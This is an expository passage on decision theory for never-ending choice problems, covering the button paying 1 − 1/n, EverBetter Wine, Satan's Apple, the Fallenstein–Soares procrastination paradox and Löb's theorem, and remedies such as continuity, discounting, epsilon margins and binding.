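In a problem that never ends, the largest payoff, which the step-by-step formulas use, may not exist. The obvious substitute is the *supremum*, the smallest number that no available payoff exceeds. Pressing the button at step n is worth 1 − 1/n, which is always less than 1, but the supremum of what the agent can still get is 1 however long it has waited. So the agent waits at every step and ends with 0, although it valued its position at 1 all along. These mistaken values still satisfy Bellman's equation, because the larger of 1 for waiting and 1 − 1/n for pressing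 is 1. In a problem with a last step, the agent would have to value an unpressed button at 0 at the end, and that would correct all the earlier values.

Self-prediction doesn't straightforwardly solve the problem either. If the agent predicts that it will press at the next step, it should wait now, but the same reasoning applies at the next step, so it should wait again and the prediction turns out false. If it predicts that it will never press, waiting is worth 0, so from step 2 onwards it should press at once, which also makes the prediction false. No policy passes the one-shot deviation test. If a policy prescribes pressing at two or more steps, the agent does better to wait at the first of them. If it prescribes pressing at one step or none, there are later steps at which following it yields 0 and pressing yields more.

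Schwarz describes a version of Professor Procrastinate who can work on her review or play the computer game Farmville. If she expects her future self to play, she has no reason to start a review she won't finish. If she expects her future self to work, she can play now and leave the work for later. She plays in both cases, so her pessimistic forecast is self-confirming, whereas the agent with the button would respond to the same forecast by pressing the button.

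An agent that learns from its own record might therefore stop putting off the press by becoming pessimistic about whether it will ever press. Suppose it starts out 99% confident that it presses half the time, gives the other 1% to never pressing, and counts only its past waits as evidence. At step 4, waiting is worth about 0.76 and pressing 0.75, so it waits again. The probability that it never presses then rises to 0.14. At step 5, waiting is worth about 0.73, so it presses and gets 0.8. Neither hypothesis described the agent correctly, but giving some weight to the worst one was enough to make it press.

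### Wine, Hell and an apple

Pollock posed a problem like this in *Noûs* in 1983, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reproduces. Good wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever, and Pollock asks when we should drink it. Unlike the button's payoff, the wine's quality has no stated upper limit. If it approaches a limit, someone who waits long enough can drink wine that is almost that good, but if it grows without limit, then whenever we drink the wine, it would have been far better at some later date.

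Pollock later proposed changing the master plan whenever this would raise its expected value. Under this rule, too, the owner might never drink the wine. "Drink it next year" is always an improvement on "drink it this year", so an owner who considered this change every year would always postpone drinking it.

Delay can also be bad in itself. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) discusses a puzzle called *Trumped*. God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. A day in Hell is as bad as a day in Heaven is good, so he accepts. Each evening, before he can collect his reward, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell. After 100 deals he has spent 100 days in Hell and is owed 200 in Heaven. He accepts every offer and stays in Hell for ever. Arntzenius and colleagues say he reasons badly,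 because he judges each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

They designed another puzzle, *Satan's Apple*, to remove that mistake. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces. Eve may eat every piece she takes, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden. She cares most about staying, and after that about eating as much apple as possible. Satan points out that she is better off taking piece 1, whichever other pieces she takes. If she takes finitely many others, one more does no harm, and if she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave anyway. The same is true of every piece, so Eve takes them all and has to leave.

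Arntzenius and colleagues reject Satan's argument in the case where Eve chooses all the pieces at once. They compare her choice to choosing an outfit. If green pants improve every outfit and there are finitely many outfits, then some outfit is best, and it must include the green pants. With infinitely many outfits there may be no best one, so this argument for wearing the pants fails. Similarly, Eve has no best selection of pieces, and she can reasonably take some large finite number.

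The puzzle is harder if Eve decides about one piece at a time, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour. If she believes that her choice about piece 1 would cause her to make the same choice about all the others, she should refuse it. If she is instead sure that no present choice affects her later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she should take each piece, even though this gets her expelled from the Garden. To defend this, they imagine a separate adviser for each piece, working in a closed cubicle and wanting the best for Eve. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37. An evidential decision theorist could object that if he recommends refusing, that is evidence that similar advisers do too. Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists, don't accept this as a reason to refuse.

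Eve is in a worse position than the agent with the button, who can end the delay with a single press and still get almost 1. At any moment before the hour is up, Eve has taken only finitely many pieces, but to stay in the Garden she must refuse infinitely many of the later ones.

### Trusting a successor to press

In the procrastination paradox, which Fallenstein and Soares trace to a 2013 note by Yudkowsky, the agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. It can press now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step with its program unchanged. Pressing now is a best policy, and pressing at any later step would be just as good.

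The agent nevertheless reasons as follows:

1. Suppose I don't press now.
2. At the next step, either I will press, or I will have found an argument that the button will get pressed later even if I don't press it then.
3. I trust my future arguments, so in both cases the button will get pressed.
4. Therefore I don't need to press now.

The agent can reason the same way at every step, so it never presses the button. It is patient and a best plan exists, but it goes wrong by trusting an argument that depends on the next version of the same argument, which depends on the one after that.

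Fallenstein and Soares formalise this with an agent that departs from a safe default action, here pressing the button, only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. If the agent's proof system includes the principle that whatever its successor proves is true, and the successor uses the same system, the agent can prove that waiting is safe. But by Löb's theorem, a system that includes this principle about its own proofs can prove anything, including falsehoods. An agent using a standard system without the principle can't complete the proof, so it presses the button. For the same reason, it can't approve harmless changes to its own program.

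A compromise is to number the proof systems and let each trust only the one below it. An agent that starts with system 7 can hand over to a successor with system 6, and so on down to system 0, which trusts none of the others. Such an agent could put off pressing seven times at most. Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory because the agent can justify only seven rewrites of itself in this way.

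The paradox also arises without formal proofs. The forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reconstructs it with a sequence of agents, each of which must press a button unless an oracle is certain that a later agent will. If the oracle were less than certain of a later press, the agent consulting it would press, and the doubt would have been mistaken. So the only consistent forecast is that some agent will certainly press the button. But each forecast is checked only against the next one, so the forecasts remain consistent even if no agent ever presses. A reader of the post observes that the argument has steps from each agent to the next but no base case. If the sequence had to end, one of the agents would press the button.

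Later work treats trust in one's own reasoning as a more general problem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reason about itself, and proposes two logics that avoid this inconsistency.

| Problem | Is there a best plan? | Why the agent fares badly |
|---|---|---|
| Button paying 1 − 1/n, or EverBetter Wine | No, a later date is always better | It keeps waiting for a better date |
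| Satan's Apple | No, one more piece is always better | Infinitely many choices, each an improvement, add up to a disaster |
| Procrastination paradox | Yes, press now or at any later step | It trusts a successor that also waits |

### The continuity condition

Requiring the utility function to be continuous can guarantee that a best policy exists. A list of infinite action sequences *converges* to a sequence s if, for each step k, every sequence from some point in the list onwards has the same action as s at step k. The utility function is *continuous* if, whenever a list of sequences converges to s, their utilities converge to the utility of s.

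For the button, the list "press at step 1", "press at step 2", "press at step 3" and so on converges to waiting for ever, because every sequence after the k-th involves waiting at step k. The utilities are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, which converge to 1. But waiting for ever has a utility of 0, so the button violates the condition.

Suppose utilities are bounded, the agent has finitely many actions at each step, and the condition holds in every world it considers possible. Then the agent attains the supremum if it always chooses an action after which some policy can still come arbitrarily close to the supremum. After any number n of its choices, some policy agrees with all of them and comes within 1/n of the supremum. As n grows, these policies converge to the agent's own policy. By continuity, their values converge to the value of the agent's policy, which must therefore equal the supremum.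 In the button example, every step of this argument holds except the continuity step. After n waits, the agent can still get within 1/n of 1 by pressing at the next step, but the policies that do this converge to never pressing, which is worth nothing.

*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* calls this pattern a discontinuity at infinity and gives Satan's Apple as an example. Taking only the first n pieces of the apple gets better as n grows, but taking all of them is far worse than the limit of these improvements. The paper argues that agents with such preferences can also be caught in a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss, even though the preferences have no obvious defect.

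The procrastination paradox also violates continuity, because pressing at step n has a utility of 1 for every n, while never pressing has a utility of 0. So a best policy can exist without continuity, but an agent that looks only at the supremum may still fail to follow it. Pressing now and waiting both appear to be worth 1, and the agent could break the tie in favour of waiting every time.

Continuity requires that actions taken late enough make almost no difference. A participant in the discussion of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* doubts that we should always want this. The participant asks whether a wonderful human civilisation that eventually died out could, if it lasted long enough, be almost as good as one that existed indefinitely. Someone who answers no has a discontinuous utility function, and requiring continuity would change what they value.

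### Discounting

One way to restore continuity is to multiply the payoff by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. Two plans that agree for the first n steps can then differ in value by at most γⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With γ at 0.9, there is a best time to press the button.

| Press at step | Payoff | Discounted to step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.81 × 0.667 = 0.54 |
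| 4 | 0.75 | 0.729 × 0.75 = 0.547 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.656 × 0.8 = 0.525 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.387 × 0.9 = 0.349 |

The agent presses at step 4. In general, at step n, waiting one more step is worthwhile only if n² × (1 − γ) is less than 1. With γ at 0.999, the agent presses at step 32 and gets a payoff of 0.969.

The discount factor γ can represent risk instead of impatience. If the button has a one in a thousand chance of failing permanently at each step, the calculation is the same as with γ = 0.999. A small risk of this kind also resolves the procrastination paradox, because pressing the button now is worth 1 and leaving it to a successor is worth at most 0.999.

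Discounting misrepresents what an agent wants if the agent isn't impatient and faces no such risk. The agent that pressed at step 4 got 0.75 when it could have had 0.99. Discounting also fails if payoffs grow faster than the discount factor shrinks them. If EverBetter Wine becomes 20% better each year and its owner uses a yearly factor of 0.9, the discounted value still rises by 8% a year, and the owner never drinks it.

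Fallenstein and Soares also use discounting to relax the limit on rewrites. There are infinite sequences of reliable proof systems in which each trusts the next, but only about claims that a finite check could refute, such as "the AI does not destroy the world before time t", for every t. "Someone will eventually press the button" isn't such a claim, since no amount of waiting would refute it. But with suitable discounting, everything after time t can add at most a known amount to the total, and that amount shrinks as t grows. The agent can therefore break the claim that one action is at least as good as another into a series of checkable claims about finite times, and can approve rewrites indefinitely.

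### A last step, fixed or moving

A deadline gives backward induction a last step to start from. If the agent must press by step 100 or get nothing, pressing at step 100 is worth 0.99 and waiting longer is worth 0. Backward induction then tells the agent to wait until step 100 and press. A deadline of 101 would have been slightly better, so whoever sets the deadline faces the original problem of choosing a number. The agent also ignores everything after the deadline, which may matter a great deal in other decisions.

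If the horizon moves forward with the agent, the agent never reaches the deadline. Suppose the agent always looks ten steps ahead. At step 1 it plans to press at step 11, at step 2 it plans to press at step 12, and at step 1,000 it plans to press at step 1,010. Each plan is the best one within its window, but the agent never presses. Looking further ahead would only make the planned press later. The agent that left its box for a chest also changed its plan because its horizon moved, but it did so only once, while this agent does so at every step.

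### Close enough to the best

When payoffs have a supremum that no policy reaches, an agent can choose a small margin ε (epsilon) and accept any policy whose value is at most ε below the supremum. If ε is 0.01, it can press at step 100 or any later step. The agent doesn't have to change its utilities or assume that the problem ends.

The agent has to choose such a policy once and follow it. If it chooses again at step 100, "press at step 200" is also within the margin, and at step 200 so is "press at step 300". Keeping to the original choice takes the kind of resolve that resolute choice requires, though the temptation is very small, since the agent gives up only about 0.0001 compared with waiting one more step. The margin is arbitrary, because a smaller one always gives a better result.

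If payoffs have no upper limit, there is no best value to get close to. Arntzenius and colleagues consider someone whom God allows to choose any finite lifespan. If the value of additional years approaches a limit, they advise picking a very large number. If every year adds the same amount, they think we can only rank the answers, with two years better than one and three better than two.

Choosing at random when to act can make the expected payoff infinite, but it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a button pays 2ⁿ at step n and the agent presses with probability 1/2 at each step. Its expected payoff is 2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + 8 × 1/8 and so on, which is an endless sum of ones. Yet seven times in eight it gets 8 or less. This is a version of the St. Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles with each toss of a coin. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points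 out that a naive agent that has just won such a game would give up its winnings and pay a fee to play again. Any amount it could win is less than the infinite value it expects from another game, so it would do this for ever and lose money each time.

### Binding oneself

If Eve can bind herself irrevocably, she can commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. There is still no best number to commit to, but she stays in the Garden and eats plenty of apple. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that a plan she can revise won't help, because after a million pieces, taking one more looks better than refusing.

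The commitment also has to be extremely reliable. Suppose Eve has resolved to refuse every later piece, but each time has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking it anyway. If she is offered infinitely many pieces, then with probability 1 she will take infinitely many and lose the Garden.

Random lapses have the opposite effect with the button. If an agent intends to wait forever but presses by accident one time in a thousand, it will eventually press with probability 1, and its average payoff is about 0.993. Rarer accidents would give a higher average, as long as they never stopped. An agent that explores at random, like Kim and Lee's version of Self-AIXI, would therefore do well with the button and badly with the apple.

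Sometimes an ordinary intention is enough. In another example from Arntzenius and colleagues, Fred must say "0" or "1" infinitely many times and wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time and always says "0". If he could have made "1" more likely by forming an intention at the start, Arntzenius and colleagues think he was irrational not to form it. If he couldn't, they find no fault in any of his choices.

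They take the same view of Eve. If she can't bind herself, she loses the Garden because she lacks a useful ability, and they don't count this against her rationality or her decision theory. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) argues that this defence has surprising implications for other debates and that we should reject it. For example, it would seem to excuse causal decision theory for its poor results in Newcomb's problem, since a causal agent that could bind itself before the prediction would commit to one-boxing. The defence is also less convincing for the button than for the apple, because the agent could secure at least 0.5 by pressing at any step after the first, even without control over its later choices.
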